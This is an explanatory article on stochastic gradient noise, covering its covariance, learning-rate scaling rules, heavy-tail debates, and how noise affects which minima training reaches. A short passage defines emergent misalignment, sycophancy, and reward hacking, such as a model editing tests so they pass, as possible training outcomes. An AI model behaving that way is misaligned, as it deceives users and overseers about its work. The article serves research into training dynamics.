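# Does the structure of gradient noise shape which behaviours and values a neural network acquires?

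## What gradient noise is and what controls it

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training. For each training example, a *loss* measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. The average loss over all the examples is a single number that depends only on the weights. The *gradient* of this average has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the average loss rises as that weight increases, so a small step against the gradient lowers the average loss. Language models are trained this way first on huge collections of text (pretraining), then on smaller, chosen data (fine-tuning), and often on scores a grader gives their answers (reinforcement learning).

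Computing the gradient on all the data for every move would cost far too much. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead draws a small random sample, a *mini-batch* of B examples, averages their gradients into an estimate g, and changes the weights w by one training step:

w′ = w − ηg

Each step of SGD subtracts ηg from the weights, where η is the learning rate and g is the average gradient on a random batch of B examples. *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues, 2017) splits this step into η times the gradient on all the data and η times the difference between g and that full gradient. The difference is the *gradient noise*. It averages zero because the batch is random, but on any single step it moves the weights away from where the full gradient would have put them.

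### A worked example

The covariance matrix Σ of the single-example gradients describes the size and shape of the noise. Its diagonal entries give the variance of the gradient for each weight, and its other entries show how the gradients for each pair of weights vary together. Averaging the gradients of B independently drawn examples divides every entry by B, so the noise in a mini-batch gradient has covariance Σ/B.

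A network with two weights and four training examples might have the per-example gradients (3, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their mean is (1, 0), and the deviations from it are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The variances are therefore 2 and 0.5 with no correlation, so the covariance matrix is Σ = diag(2, 0.5). A batch of two drawn with replacement halves both variances, to 1 and 0.25. Drawing without replacement, as most training code does within one pass through the data, reduces them further, to 2/3 and 1/6. The ratio of the two variances is 4:1 in all three cases. So batch size controls the strength of the noise at a given point, while the data and the current weights control its shape.

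Noise that is larger in some directions than in others is *anisotropic*. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2019) argued in *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* that real networks have anisotropic gradient noise. A covariance matrix doesn't fully describe the noise. For example, *heavy-tailed* noise, in which very large values are much more common than under a normal distribution, can have the same covariance as noise without such large values.

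In the example, dividing the total variance, 2.5, by the squared length of the mean gradient, 1, gives a *gradient noise scale* of 2.5. At about that batch size, noise and signal are equally strong.

### The linear scaling rule

One step of plain SGD adds noise with covariance η²Σ/B to the weights, so the noise per step depends on more than the ratio η/B. Over k steps, if the gradient hardly changes, the weights move kη times the gradient and accumulate noise with covariance kη²Σ/B. Dividing by kη gives the noise covariance per unit of progress, (η/B)Σ, which is why η/B is called the *noise temperature*.

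In the example, two steps with batches of two at η = 0.1 move the weights by (−0.2, 0) on average, with noise variances of 0.02 and 0.005. One step with a batch of four at η = 0.2 also uses four draws and gives exactly the same average move and variances. With batches of four and η still at 0.1, the same average move takes two steps and twice the data, and the noise variances are halved.

The *linear scaling rule* for SGD therefore multiplies the learning rate by k when the batch size is multiplied by k. Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (*Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, 2017) used it to raise the batch size for an image classifier from 256 to 8,192 images without losing accuracy, which cut training from 29 hours on 8 processors to one hour on 256. The rule did not work well on its own early in training, when the gradient changes quickly, so they increased the learning rate gradually over the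 first five passes through the data. With batches larger than roughly 8,000 images, accuracy fell quickly. Jastrzębski and colleagues found nearly matching learning curves for η = 0.001 with B = 128 and η = 0.005 with B = 640, and a worse match when they scaled η by the square root of the batch size.

The rule rests on approximating SGD as a continuous random process. *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)* (Li, Malladi and Arora, 2021) describes one way this approximation fails. For networks with normalization layers, which include most popular designs, it holds only if the squared gradient is smaller than the gradient's variance late in training. Very large batches violate that condition.

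### Momentum, Adam and Muon

Developers seldom train language models with plain SGD. They usually use optimizers that rescale or rotate the gradient before it changes the weights. *Update geometry* is the general term for these transformations.

With momentum, each update follows a running sum of past gradients, with older gradients weighted less. Noise that changes direction from step to step partly cancels in this sum, while gradients that keep pointing the same way add up. According to *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), a momentum coefficient m affects the temperature as if the learning rate were η/(1−m) instead of η, so a typical m of 0.9 multiplies the temperature by ten.

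Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient, and moves the weight by the learning rate η times the first average divided by the square root of the second. A weight with tiny gradients can therefore move as far as a weight with large ones. AdamW, a variant commonly used to train language models, also shrinks all weights slightly at each step (weight decay).

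Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole, whereas Adam scales each entry separately (*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, 2026). Muon factors the momentum matrix into USVᵀ, where S holds the strengths of the matrix's separate directions, and replaces it with UVᵀ, which gives every direction the same strength. The practical algorithm only approximates this result and leaves directions with very small strengths below the common level, a limitation that *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) examines. Muon has been used to train large language models, including Kimi-K2 and GLM-4.5, according to *Turbo-Muon* (2025).

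All this changes the noise that reaches the weights. In the example, ignoring Adam's momentum, each gradient entry is divided by the square root of its average square. With a batch of one, this changes the noise variances from 2 and 0.5 to 0.67 and 1, so the second weight now gets more noise than the first. With a batch of two, the variances after division are 0.5 and 1. The second weight, whose average gradient is zero, therefore gets as much noise per step from a batch of two as from a batch of one.

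### The square-root rule

That last observation is why η/B is the wrong measure for Adam. In *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) analysed the case where noise of size σ is much larger than the true gradient. Adam's denominator is then about σ, so the noise in each step has size η at any batch size. Batch size affects the useful part of the step, which is η/σ times the gradient, because σ shrinks as 1/√B. Over k steps, the weights move kη/σ times the gradient and accumulate noise variance kη². To keep both the same with a batch κ times larger and κ times fewer steps, the learning rate has to grow by a factor of √κ. The full rule also shortens Adam's running averages to match. Here η/√B, rather than η/B, plays the role of temperature.

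The table shows the results of both calculations for a batch four times larger and the same amount of data. Each figure is relative to the original run, and we assume the gradient stays roughly constant.

| Learning rate | SGD: average movement | SGD: noise variance | Adam: average movement | Adam: noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | ¼ | 1/16 | ½ | ¼ |
| doubled | ½ | ¼ | 1 | 1 |
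| quadrupled | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

An experimenter who holds η/B constant under Adam, believing this keeps the noise constant, gets the result in the bottom row, where the weights travel twice as far and accumulate four times the noise variance.

The empirical evidence for the square-root rule is decent but uneven. In *OpenGNS*, Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded the gradient noise scale through 433 training runs with AdamW. In some language and image-generation runs, quadrupling the batch size and doubling the learning rate gave nearly identical curves. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) doubled the batch size during pretraining and multiplied the learning rate by √2. Their run reached slightly better loss than the original in 43% fewer steps.

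An older paper, *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, seems to conflict with this. It reports that cutting η/B sixteenfold raised the noise scale sixteenfold in a language model trained with Adam, whether the change came from η or from B. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) repeated the test on a 111-million-parameter language model and reproduced the effect of η but not that of B. The older test may have been too short. It lasted between 100 and 1,500 steps, and Adam's average of squared gradients needed about 1,000 steps to adjust fully. While that average barely changes, Adam behaves like SGD with a fixed learning rate for each weight, so η/B is the right ratio after all.

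The square-root rule doesn't always work best either. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, tried 216 scaling rules for a language model that used Muon for its matrices and AdamW for the rest. The best rule overall kept the learning rates fixed and raised weight decay in proportion to the batch size. On an image task, the square-root rule worked best. In a simplified model, they found that the best exponent moves from about one half towards one as a direction's curvature grows relative to its noise, so different directions in the same network can need different rules.

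### From noise to values

A *minimum* is a point where the gradient is zero and no small move lowers the loss. The *curvature* describes how quickly the loss rises around it, and the *Hessian* H, the matrix of second derivatives, gives the curvature in every direction. A minimum is *sharp* if the loss rises steeply around it and *flat* if the loss rises slowly. Large networks can have many minima that fit the training data equally well but perform differently on new data. *Implicit bias* is the tendency of a training method to reach some of these solutions rather than others. One much-discussed form is *simplicity bias*, the tendency to learn simple or dominant features first, or to learn only those. The simple feature is sometimes *spurious*, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere, as when a classifier recognizes cows by the grass behind them.

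Whether gradient noise shapes a network's values depends on a chain of three links.

The link from noise to solution concerns whether different noise, with everything else equal, leads the weights to a different minimum. Experimenters can test this fairly directly by changing the noise and measuring where training ends up.

The link from solution to behaviour on new inputs does not come free with it, because different weights can compute almost the same function. Jastrzębski and colleagues, who argue that noise favours flat minima, accept that there are sharp minima which make similar predictions. A difference in flatness matters here only if it changes outputs on inputs outside the training set. For language models the outputs of interest include refusals, where the model declines a request, and three kinds of failure:

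- *Emergent misalignment* is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task.
- *Reward hacking* is earning reward through a flaw in the grader without doing the intended task, for instance by editing a program's tests so that they pass.
- *Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy.

The link from behaviour to values is the hardest to establish. A refusal rate describes a model's outputs on one set of prompts, and a shift of a few points on one benchmark could reflect only a changed sensitivity to phrasing. To count as a value, a tendency would at least have to hold across wordings, topics and situations, and predict what the model does when that tendency conflicts with another.

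### What else changes with the settings

In ordinary training, researchers can adjust gradient noise only indirectly, by changing the batch size, the learning rate or its schedule (how the learning rate changes during training). Each of these also affects other things.

Most obviously, a larger batch means fewer steps on a fixed amount of data. In the language-model runs of Dang and colleagues, 1.7 billion tokens (word fragments) give about 13,000 steps at a batch size of 128,000 tokens and only about 800 at 2 million. If the number of steps is fixed instead, the large-batch run trains on sixteen times as much data.

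As the table shows, the distance a run moves from its starting point also changes. This matters most in fine-tuning, where the starting model already has behaviours such as refusal. A run that moves further may lose more of these behaviours, regardless of its noise.

Runs can also differ in their final loss. A run with too few or too small steps stops before it has learned the task, while SGD with a constant learning rate keeps hovering above the bottom of a minimum. Jastrzębski and colleagues calculated the expected height as (η/4B) times the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, assuming a bowl-shaped loss with its bottom at zero and noise whose covariance equals the Hessian. Under these assumptions, doubling the temperature would double the leftover loss. Retuning the learning rate does not always remove these differences. When Dang and colleagues raised the batch size sixteenfold partway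 through pretraining and adjusted the learning rate by the square-root rule, the loss got worse. Keeping small-batch updates in the 768 sharpest of about 85 million directions removed between 35% and 59.5% of the gap for most starting points. Keeping them in 768 random directions removed almost none of it.

Changing the batch size or learning rate has other side effects that are easier to miss. Adam averages squared gradients over a roughly fixed number of steps, so with a larger batch the average covers more data. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) traced the poor performance previously found with very small batches to the length of this average. Once they adjusted it, even a batch of one trained stably. In AdamW, the learning rate also multiplies weight decay, so raising the learning rate shrinks the weights faster. In some image networks,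 batch normalization rescales each example using statistics of its batch, and Goyal and colleagues point out that changing the number of examples used to compute those statistics changes the loss function itself.

Batch size can seem to affect model quality simply because some batch sizes were tuned better than others. In *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained 168,160 models across 35 combinations of network, data and algorithm. They concluded that differences in tuning and computing budget largely explain why earlier studies disagreed about how batch size affects model quality, and they found no evidence that larger batches hurt performance on new data.

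A *matched-loss comparison* deals with part of this by comparing runs once they have reached the same training loss, so that one model has not simply learned more than the other. The runs can still differ in the number of steps taken and the distance moved, so an experimenter who wants to attribute a difference between the models to the noise has to measure or control those separately.

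## What measurements show about the shape of the noise

### Noise and curvature

The covariance matrix Σ has one row and one column for each weight. Zhu and colleagues studied an image classifier with 11,330 weights, so its Σ has about 128 million entries. For a language model with 287 million weights, Σ would have about 80 quadrillion entries, far too many to store, so researchers who study larger models have to rely on summary numbers.

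One such number is Tr(HΣ), the sum of the diagonal entries of the product of the Hessian and the covariance matrix. It weights the noise in each direction by the curvature there, and near a minimum it is proportional to the average increase in loss that noise causes in one step. In the two-weight example, where Σ = diag(2, 0.5), Tr(HΣ) is 20.05 if the curvatures are 10 and 0.1. Isotropic noise with the same total variance has a variance of 1.25 in each direction and gives about 12.6. The ratio of the first value to the second can't exceed 2 with two weights, but it can reach D with D weights.

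Zhu and colleagues first trained their classifier without gradient noise, using 3,000 steps of full gradient descent on 1,200 images of clothing, 200 of which had random labels. The trained network fitted every label. Curvature at that point was very uneven. The 140th largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (its curvature along one of its principal directions) was only about 1% of the largest, and little more than 1% of directions had curvature above that level. When they started SGD from this point with batches of 20, Tr(HΣ) was well above the value for isotropic noise of equal strength, which in theory means faster escape from sharp minima. In networks with a single hidden layer, the ratio of Tr(HΣ) to the isotropic value grew as the number of hidden units rose from 32 to 512. Late in the SGD run, Tr(HΣ) was about ten million times smaller than at the start, so a measurement at one point in training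 is a poor guide to its value at another.

None of this shows that Σ and H are equal. A direct check of the match divided the sharpest direction's share of the noise by its share of the curvature, a ratio that is 1 if Σ is proportional to H. The ratio was large enough for the theorem about escape, but that theorem requires much less than a match in every direction.

We can expect some match between Σ and the Hessian near a minimum. The average gradient is small there, so Σ is almost the same as the average of ggᵀ over single-example gradients g, which statisticians call the Fisher matrix. When the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, as in language-model pretraining, the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian if the model's probabilities are correct and the data are plentiful. The match can therefore fail early in training, when the average gradient is still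 large, or at any time if the model's probabilities are wrong. A small classifier that has memorized 200 random labels hardly meets these conditions, so the match between its Σ and Hessian needs another explanation.

With squared-error loss, gradient noise can have the Hessian's shape but a much smaller size. If an example has error r, and v is the gradient of the network's output on it, then the example's gradient is rv. It contributes r²vvᵀ to the Fisher matrix and roughly vvᵀ to the Hessian. The two contributions have the same direction, but the one to the Fisher matrix is scaled by the squared error. If errors are about equally large on all examples, the noise covariance Σ has the shape of the Hessian H, and its size shrinks with the loss. Zhu and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and a fixed output layer. They forced the outputs to stay at least δ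 away from the labels, so near a minimum the Fisher matrix can be as small as δ² times the Hessian. In their experiment δ was 0.001, so the noise could have the Hessian's shape at a millionth of its size.

When errors differ in size across examples, the noise and the curvature can differ even in shape. Suppose two examples have v = (1, 0) and errors of 1 and −1, and two others have v = (0, 1) and errors of 0.1 and −0.1. The average gradient is zero and the curvature is 0.5 in both directions, but the noise variances are 0.5 and 0.005. A few mislabelled or badly fitted examples can thus concentrate the noise in directions with no more curvature than the rest.

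### The dispute over heavy tails

The *tail index* α describes how quickly large values become rare. In heavy-tailed noise with index α, the chance of a value above x falls like x^−α when x is large. With α = 1.2, doubling x cuts that chance by a factor of only 2.3. With normal noise, doubling x from three to six standard deviations cuts it by a factor of more than a million. Most work on gradient noise uses *α-stable* distributions, for which α is at most 2. The normal distribution is the one with α = 2, and all the others have infinite variance.

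A value of α well below 2 would undermine much of the previous section, because the noise would have no covariance matrix and larger batches would do little to reduce it. The sum of k independent α-stable values is k^(1/α) times as widely spread as one of them, so averaging 64 examples reduces normal noise (α = 2) by a factor of eight but noise with α = 1.2 by only a factor of two. Such noise would also cause sudden large jumps that could carry the weights out of a minimum in one step.

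Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, found values like this when they trained fully connected and convolutional networks with plain SGD on standard sets of small images. They estimated α for the gradient noise every 100 steps. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, α was between 1.1 and 1.2 for fully connected networks and between 1.0 and 1.1 for convolutional networks large enough to do well. As they varied the batch size, α stayed nearly constant in a network of depth 2 and moved within a small range at depth 4. This is odd if each example's gradient has finite variance, because averages over larger batches should then look more and more normal.

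Two years later, Wang, Oh and Rhee (2021), in *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-Tailed Noise*, reached the opposite conclusion for similar tasks. They wanted to inject heavy-tailed noise artificially and needed to know whether ordinary SGD already had it. They applied four methods at the beginning, middle and end of training:

- Quantile plots compare the noise with known distributions. The tails were much lighter than a power law with an index of 2 or even 10, and lay between a lognormal and a normal distribution.
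- Mean residual life is the average amount by which values above a threshold exceed it. It grows without limit for heavy tails, but here it fell as the threshold rose.
- Hill plots estimate a power-law index from the largest values only. The estimates were mostly above 10 and almost never below 2.
- PLFIT also fits a power law, but chooses from the data where the tail begins. Its estimates ran from 5.0 to 35.1, with eight of the fifteen above 10.

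An index of 10 from a Hill plot or PLFIT means that the noise would have finite variance if it followed a power law. It doesn't show that the noise does follow one, because both methods return an index even for data that have no power-law tail.

### Why the estimators disagree

The 2019 estimator splits a long list of numbers into groups, adds up each group, and compares the typical size of a sum with the typical size of a single number. It doesn't single out extreme values. With groups of 1,000 independent numbers, the sums are typically about 32 times as large as the single numbers if the numbers are normally distributed, and 1,000 times as large if α = 1. Şimşekli and colleagues joined the noise values for all weights and mini-batches into one list. This is valid if the noise in different weights is independent and equally strong, but anisotropic noise can violate both conditions.

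Suppose the noise in every weight is normal, but a tenth of the weights, scattered evenly through the list, have noise 100 times as strong as the others. Most single entries are small, but the few strong ones dominate every sum, so sums of 1,000 entries are about 630 times as large as a typical entry. The estimator then returns α ≈ 1.07, even though the noise has no heavy tails. Positive correlation between the noise in neighbouring weights also lowers the estimate, because correlated values add up faster than independent ones.

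This would also explain why batch size hardly affected the estimate. A batch 100 times larger shrinks normally distributed noise tenfold in every weight, so the ratio of sums to entries does not change, and neither does the estimate.

Tests on individual weights fit this explanation. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) ran a standard test of normality on individual entries of the gradient noise in AlexNet, a convolutional image network. Only a small part of the noise failed the test, and the entries shown as passing had α = 2. The paper also objects that the estimator assumes a distribution with infinite variance and measures only how heavy its tail is. At fixed weights, the variance must be finite because a finite training set can produce only finitely many different gradients, so an α below 2 can at best describe the noise over a limited range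 of sizes.

The 2019 team avoided the older methods because Hill's estimator and its relatives can fail on α-stable data, as they point out in a longer version of the study, *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). That is a fair objection to two of Wang and colleagues' four methods, but it doesn't apply to the quantile plots or the mean residual life. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021), which studies a reinforcement-learning algorithm, instead reduces each noisy gradient to its length before estimating α. This avoids the assumption that weights are independent, but a wide spread of lengths can reflect anisotropy rather than heavy tails. Isotropic normal noise in millions of dimensions has almost the same length every time, whereas normal noise concentrated in a few directions varies a lot in length.

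So for image networks, the 2019 numbers are probably better evidence that the amount of noise differs greatly between weights than that the noise in any one weight has infinite variance. Some of the remaining disagreement is about what "heavy-tailed" means. A power law with an index of 5 and a lognormal distribution are both heavy-tailed by the usual mathematical definition, but both have finite variance, and the 2019 theory depends on infinite variance.

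### Heavy-tailed weights from normal noise

The trained weights can have a heavy-tailed distribution even if the gradient noise does not. *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD* (2020) concerns this distribution, which is the spread of positions the weights take up if SGD runs for a long time. Wang and colleagues point out that the heaviness of its tail depends on the learning rate and batch size, and that the noise itself need not be heavy-tailed.

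It does require noise whose strength depends on where the weights are. If the noise is normally distributed and equally strong everywhere, only the pull back towards the minimum grows with distance, so the weights seldom stray far and their distribution is normal. With squared-error loss, however, the errors grow as the weights move away from the minimum, and the noise grows with them. The noise then grows in proportion to the pull, so a run of unlucky steps can carry the weights far from the minimum.

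Jiao and Keller-Ressel (2024), in *Emergence of heavy tails in homogenized stochastic gradient descent*, worked this out for linear regression. Homogenized SGD is a continuous approximation of SGD driven only by normal noise. Near a minimum, the noise in a mini-batch gradient has covariance of about

(2/B) × loss × H

where the loss is the average over the data. This is the result for roughly equal errors given above, but now the loss changes as the weights move. Without weight decay, the tail index of the weights can't exceed

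1 + 2B/(ηh)

where h is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

For a learning rate with ηh = 1, this limit is 3 at a batch size of 1 and 65 at a batch size of 32. The real index can be lower because the noise in any one direction grows with the total loss across all directions. Jiao and Keller-Ressel's lower bound falls as the number of directions with substantial curvature grows. Their bounds were close to the index they measured in SGD runs. Jiao and Keller-Ressel suggest that the weights follow something like Student's t-distribution rather than an α-stable one.

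The limit depends on η/B, the noise temperature, so a run at a higher temperature has heavier-tailed weights even though the noise at each step is normally distributed. A heavy-tailed histogram of weights is therefore not evidence of heavy-tailed gradient noise. The result covers only a bowl-shaped loss, plain SGD, and a constant learning rate held long enough for the distribution to settle. Language-model training normally meets none of these conditions.

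The same effect can mislead people who measure the noise. Gradients collected over many steps mix periods of strong and weak noise, so they can look heavy-tailed even if the noise at each step is normally distributed. Researchers can avoid this by holding the weights fixed and drawing many batches.

### Measurements on language models

Some papers treat heavy-tailed noise in language models as established. *Sign Operator for Coping with Heavy-Tailed Noise in Non-Convex Optimization* (2025), for example, uses a 130-million-parameter language model as a test case on the grounds that such tasks are known to have heavy-tailed noise. It cites work from 2020 for this.

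The most detailed recent measurement had more mixed results. Zhang and Lin (2026), in *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, trained a language model with 287 million parameters and saved it at eight points. At each point they held the weights fixed and compared the gradients of 32 batches, each containing 256 text sequences and about half a million tokens. They applied the 2019 estimator to each weight matrix separately. For the four attention matrices, which control how the model combines information from different positions in the text, α was close to 2. In each block, a small network called an MLP then processes every position. The MLP's first matrix had slightly heavier tails, and its second had an α between about 1.18 and 1.27.

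The attention result shows that the estimator doesn't automatically return low values on real networks. The low value for the second MLP matrix could still come from pooling. In this model, negative numbers are set to zero and the rest are squared before they enter that matrix, so the strength of the noise probably differs greatly between its columns. Zhang and Lin call their α a descriptive estimate for the pooled values, which seems right. On a small image network, the same procedure gave 1.12 to 1.25, much like the results from 2019. They also found that noise generally grew with the size of the gradient, although in some groups of matrices it hardly changed.

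*Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports heavier tails in the gradient noise of nanoGPT, a small language model. Its quantile plots for randomly chosen single weights show more large values than a normal distribution would produce. Because each plot covers one weight, pooling across weights cannot distort it. The plots are good evidence that the noise is not exactly normal, but not that its variance is infinite, since any moderately heavy tail would bend them in the same direction. Other plots in the paper combine gradients from successive training steps, so changes in the strength of the noise may account for part of their spread.

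Rare words could plausibly cause such tails. A weight that matters mainly for one rare word gets almost no gradient from most batches and a large one when the word appears. Its noise is far from normally distributed until batches are big enough to contain the word regularly. For these weights, unlike in the 2019 results, batch size should therefore change the shape of the noise as well as its strength.

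Fewer studies have measured gradient noise during fine-tuning. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a careful way to measure it for LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The procedure holds the trainable weights constant and records the size of the gradient noise in each mini-batch. However, the task is classification, not training on the kind of open-ended answers that could make a model more sycophantic or less likely to refuse.

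These measurements at language-model scale all cover the tails or overall size of the noise. None compares the noise covariance with the Hessian, which Zhu and colleagues did for 11,330 weights. Zhang and Lin also trained models with 539 million and 1.39 billion parameters, but measured the noise only in their smallest model.

### The gap between Adam and SGD

Adam usually trains language models much better than SGD does. An early explanation was that gradient noise is heavy-tailed, and that the occasional huge gradients disrupt SGD more than Adam. Researchers proposed this in 2020 after finding heavy-tailed noise in Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and nearly normal noise in convolutional image networks. The result for convolutional networks is hard to reconcile with the heavy tails (α of 1.0 to 1.1) that Şimşekli and colleagues had reported for them.

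Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, found that small batches close the performance gap between SGD and Adam. This is evidence against gradient noise as the cause of the gap, because smaller batches give noisier gradients and should then widen it. They trained a model with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens, using batches of 64, 256 or 1,024 sequences, and tuned the learning rate and momentum of both optimizers. Adam did about equally well at all three batch sizes, while SGD with momentum matched it at 64 and fell further behind as the batch grew. In longer runs with batches of 8 and 16 sequences, SGD beat Adam on models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Earlier experiments by Kunstner and others, which Srećković and colleagues cite, found that the gap remains, and even grows, when every step uses all the data and there is no gradient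 noise.

Kunstner and others proposed rare words as the cause instead. Word frequencies are themselves heavy-tailed, whatever the distribution of the gradient noise, with a few very common words and many rare ones. SGD reduces the loss on rare words much more slowly than Adam does. Srećković and colleagues tested the idea by sorting tokens into ten groups by frequency. With batches of 1,024, SGD did worse than Adam in every group, and the gap was widest for rare tokens. With batches of 64, rare tokens caused no such problem, although the mix of common and rare tokens in the data was the same. So unequal word frequencies can make the gap worse, but they don't produce one at every batch size.

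The number of steps explains more. With batches of 1,024, a run takes only a sixteenth as many steps as with batches of 64, and SGD's average step at a given learning rate is no larger, so it makes less progress. Adam behaves more like an optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. If an entry has true gradient g and the noise from single examples is normal with standard deviation σ, the average signed step is η times

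erf(√(B/2) · g/σ)

where erf is a function that rises almost in a straight line at first and then levels off at 1. For g/σ = 0.05, this gives 0.31 at a batch size of 64 and 0.89 at 1,024. Less noise means that the sign is right more often, so each step makes more progress. Srećković and colleagues found that SGD kept improving when they gave it more steps at a large batch size, and that it could eventually catch up with Adam.

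They also separated the direction of the update from its size. At a batch size of 1,024, steps with Adam's direction and SGD's size worked about as well as Adam, while steps with SGD's direction and Adam's size worked about as badly as SGD. Limiting the largest 10% of momentum entries at each step helped SGD but didn't close the gap. These entries were most common in the normalization layers but appeared throughout the network. At large batch sizes, then, Adam's advantage comes mainly from the direction of its updates, so if models trained with Adam and SGD behaved differently, that would not by itself be evidence that gradient noise was the cause.

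## What theory predicts about the solutions noise selects

Many minima fit a large network's training data equally well, and they often form connected valleys instead of separate bowls. Full-batch gradient descent stops at the first minimum it reaches. Gradient noise could change the outcome by knocking the weights out of a minimum, preventing them from settling there, pushing them towards networks with fewer working parts, or moving them slowly along a valley floor. Theorists have worked out all four effects, almost always for plain SGD.

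### Escape from a minimum

Suppose that the weights sit exactly at a minimum with Hessian H. The gradient on all the data is zero there, so the next SGD step consists only of noise. A small displacement ε raises the loss by ½εᵀHε. The noise in one step has covariance η²Σ/B, so the average increase is

(η²/2B) · Tr(HΣ)

While the weights are still close to the minimum, the pull back towards it is weak, and the increases in loss from successive steps add up. Zhu and colleagues use this early rise in loss as their measure of escape. They derived the indicator Tr(HΣ) from the continuous approximation of SGD.

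With the curvatures from the earlier example, H = diag(10, 0.1), and a total noise variance of 2, isotropic noise gives Tr(HΣ) = 10.1. Noise aligned with the curvature, Σ = diag(1.9, 0.1), gives 19.01, so the loss rises almost twice as fast. The shape of the noise matters only because the curvature is uneven. If the curvature were 5 in both directions, any noise with a total variance of 2 would give 10.

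The derivation assumes a small learning rate, a bowl-shaped loss and normally distributed noise that stays the same as the weights move. Even then, Tr(HΣ) describes only the beginning. If C is the covariance that the noise adds per unit of time, the expected loss at time t is

¼ Tr((I − e^(−2Ht)) C)

which levels off at ¼ Tr(C). With a total variance of 2, that is 0.5 for both kinds of noise in the example, because the sharp direction gets more noise but also a stronger pull back. So aligned noise of constant strength raises the loss faster than isotropic noise, but not further. And a rise in loss isn't yet an escape, since the weights can be high up the wall of a basin and still fall back.

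To move from one minimum to another, the weights have to cross a barrier of higher loss. With normally distributed noise they have to climb it, and the expected time grows exponentially with its height. Şimşekli and colleagues point out that this doesn't fit the popular idea that SGD favours wide minima, because a slight increase in the barrier's height affects the escape time more than a large difference in width. Under α-stable noise with α below 2, a single jump can clear the barrier, so the escape time depends on the width of the basin and not on the barrier's height.

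When the noise is weak, escape takes far longer under normal noise than under heavy-tailed noise. For noise of strength ε and a wall of height h, the expected escape time grows like e^(2h/ε²) in the normal case and like 1/ε^α in the heavy-tailed case. With h = 1, reducing ε from 0.5 to 0.25 makes this time about 26 billion times longer under normal noise, but only 2.3 times longer under heavy-tailed noise with α = 1.2. If two neighbouring minima lie at distances of 1 and 2 from the peak between them, then under heavy-tailed noise with α = 1.2 the weight stays in the wider basin 2.3 times as long as in the narrower one, however deep the narrower one is.

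These formulas apply to a single weight in the limit of weak noise. They also require positive curvature at every minimum, whereas the loss of a large network is almost flat in most directions. Most importantly, they require noise with infinite variance, and measurements on real networks give little support for that.

### Which minima SGD can stay at

The calculation for normal noise kept its strength constant, but with squared-error loss the noise near a minimum grows with the loss, with the covariance of about (2/B) × loss × H given earlier. Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, used this to work out which minima SGD can stay at. Putting this noise into the formula for the one-step increase gives

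expected loss after the step ≥ (η²/B) · ‖H‖² · loss before the step

where ‖H‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H. If the factor in front of the loss is above 1, the expected loss grows exponentially and SGD leaves. It can therefore stay only where

‖H‖ ≤ √B/η

The full theorem has an extra constant on the right, which is larger if the noise is less well aligned with the curvature.

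For H = diag(10, 0.1), the largest eigenvalue is 10 and ‖H‖ is almost exactly 10. With η = 0.15, full gradient descent can stay at this minimum because the largest eigenvalue is below the limit of 2/η, which is 13.3. For SGD with a batch size of 1, the limit on ‖H‖ is 6.7, so the expected loss grows by a factor of at least 2.25 per step, or more than 3,000 in ten steps. With a batch size of 4, the limit rises to 13.3 and the bound no longer rules this minimum out. SGD could still be unstable there, because the derivation includes only the noise.

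The limit depends on √B/η, while the noise temperature depends on η/B. Multiplying both η and B by four, following the linear scaling rule, keeps the temperature the same but halves √B/η. Two runs at the same temperature can therefore differ in which minima are available to them.

Both the size and the shape of the noise matter for this result. Because the noise grows with the loss, a step that raises the loss also makes the next step noisier. If the noise had a fixed upper limit, the expected loss could rise only in proportion to the number of steps. If the noise grew with the loss but was isotropic, most of it would go into flat directions, where it doesn't change the loss. The bound would then be Tr(H) ≤ √(pB)/η for a network with p weights. With a million weights, a single sharp direction could be 1,000 times sharper than aligned noise allows, so training would reach the ordinary limit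 of 2/η long before this bound.

Wu and colleagues checked the prediction by training networks with full gradient descent and then switching to SGD at the same learning rate. SGD left the minimum within about ten steps. Neither theory of escape described above explains such speed in large networks. With normal noise, the escape time grows exponentially with the height of the wall. With heavy-tailed noise, it depends on the size of the basin, which grows exponentially with the number of weights. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the final ‖H‖ hardly depended on model size, and in some models, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19, it was close to the bound.

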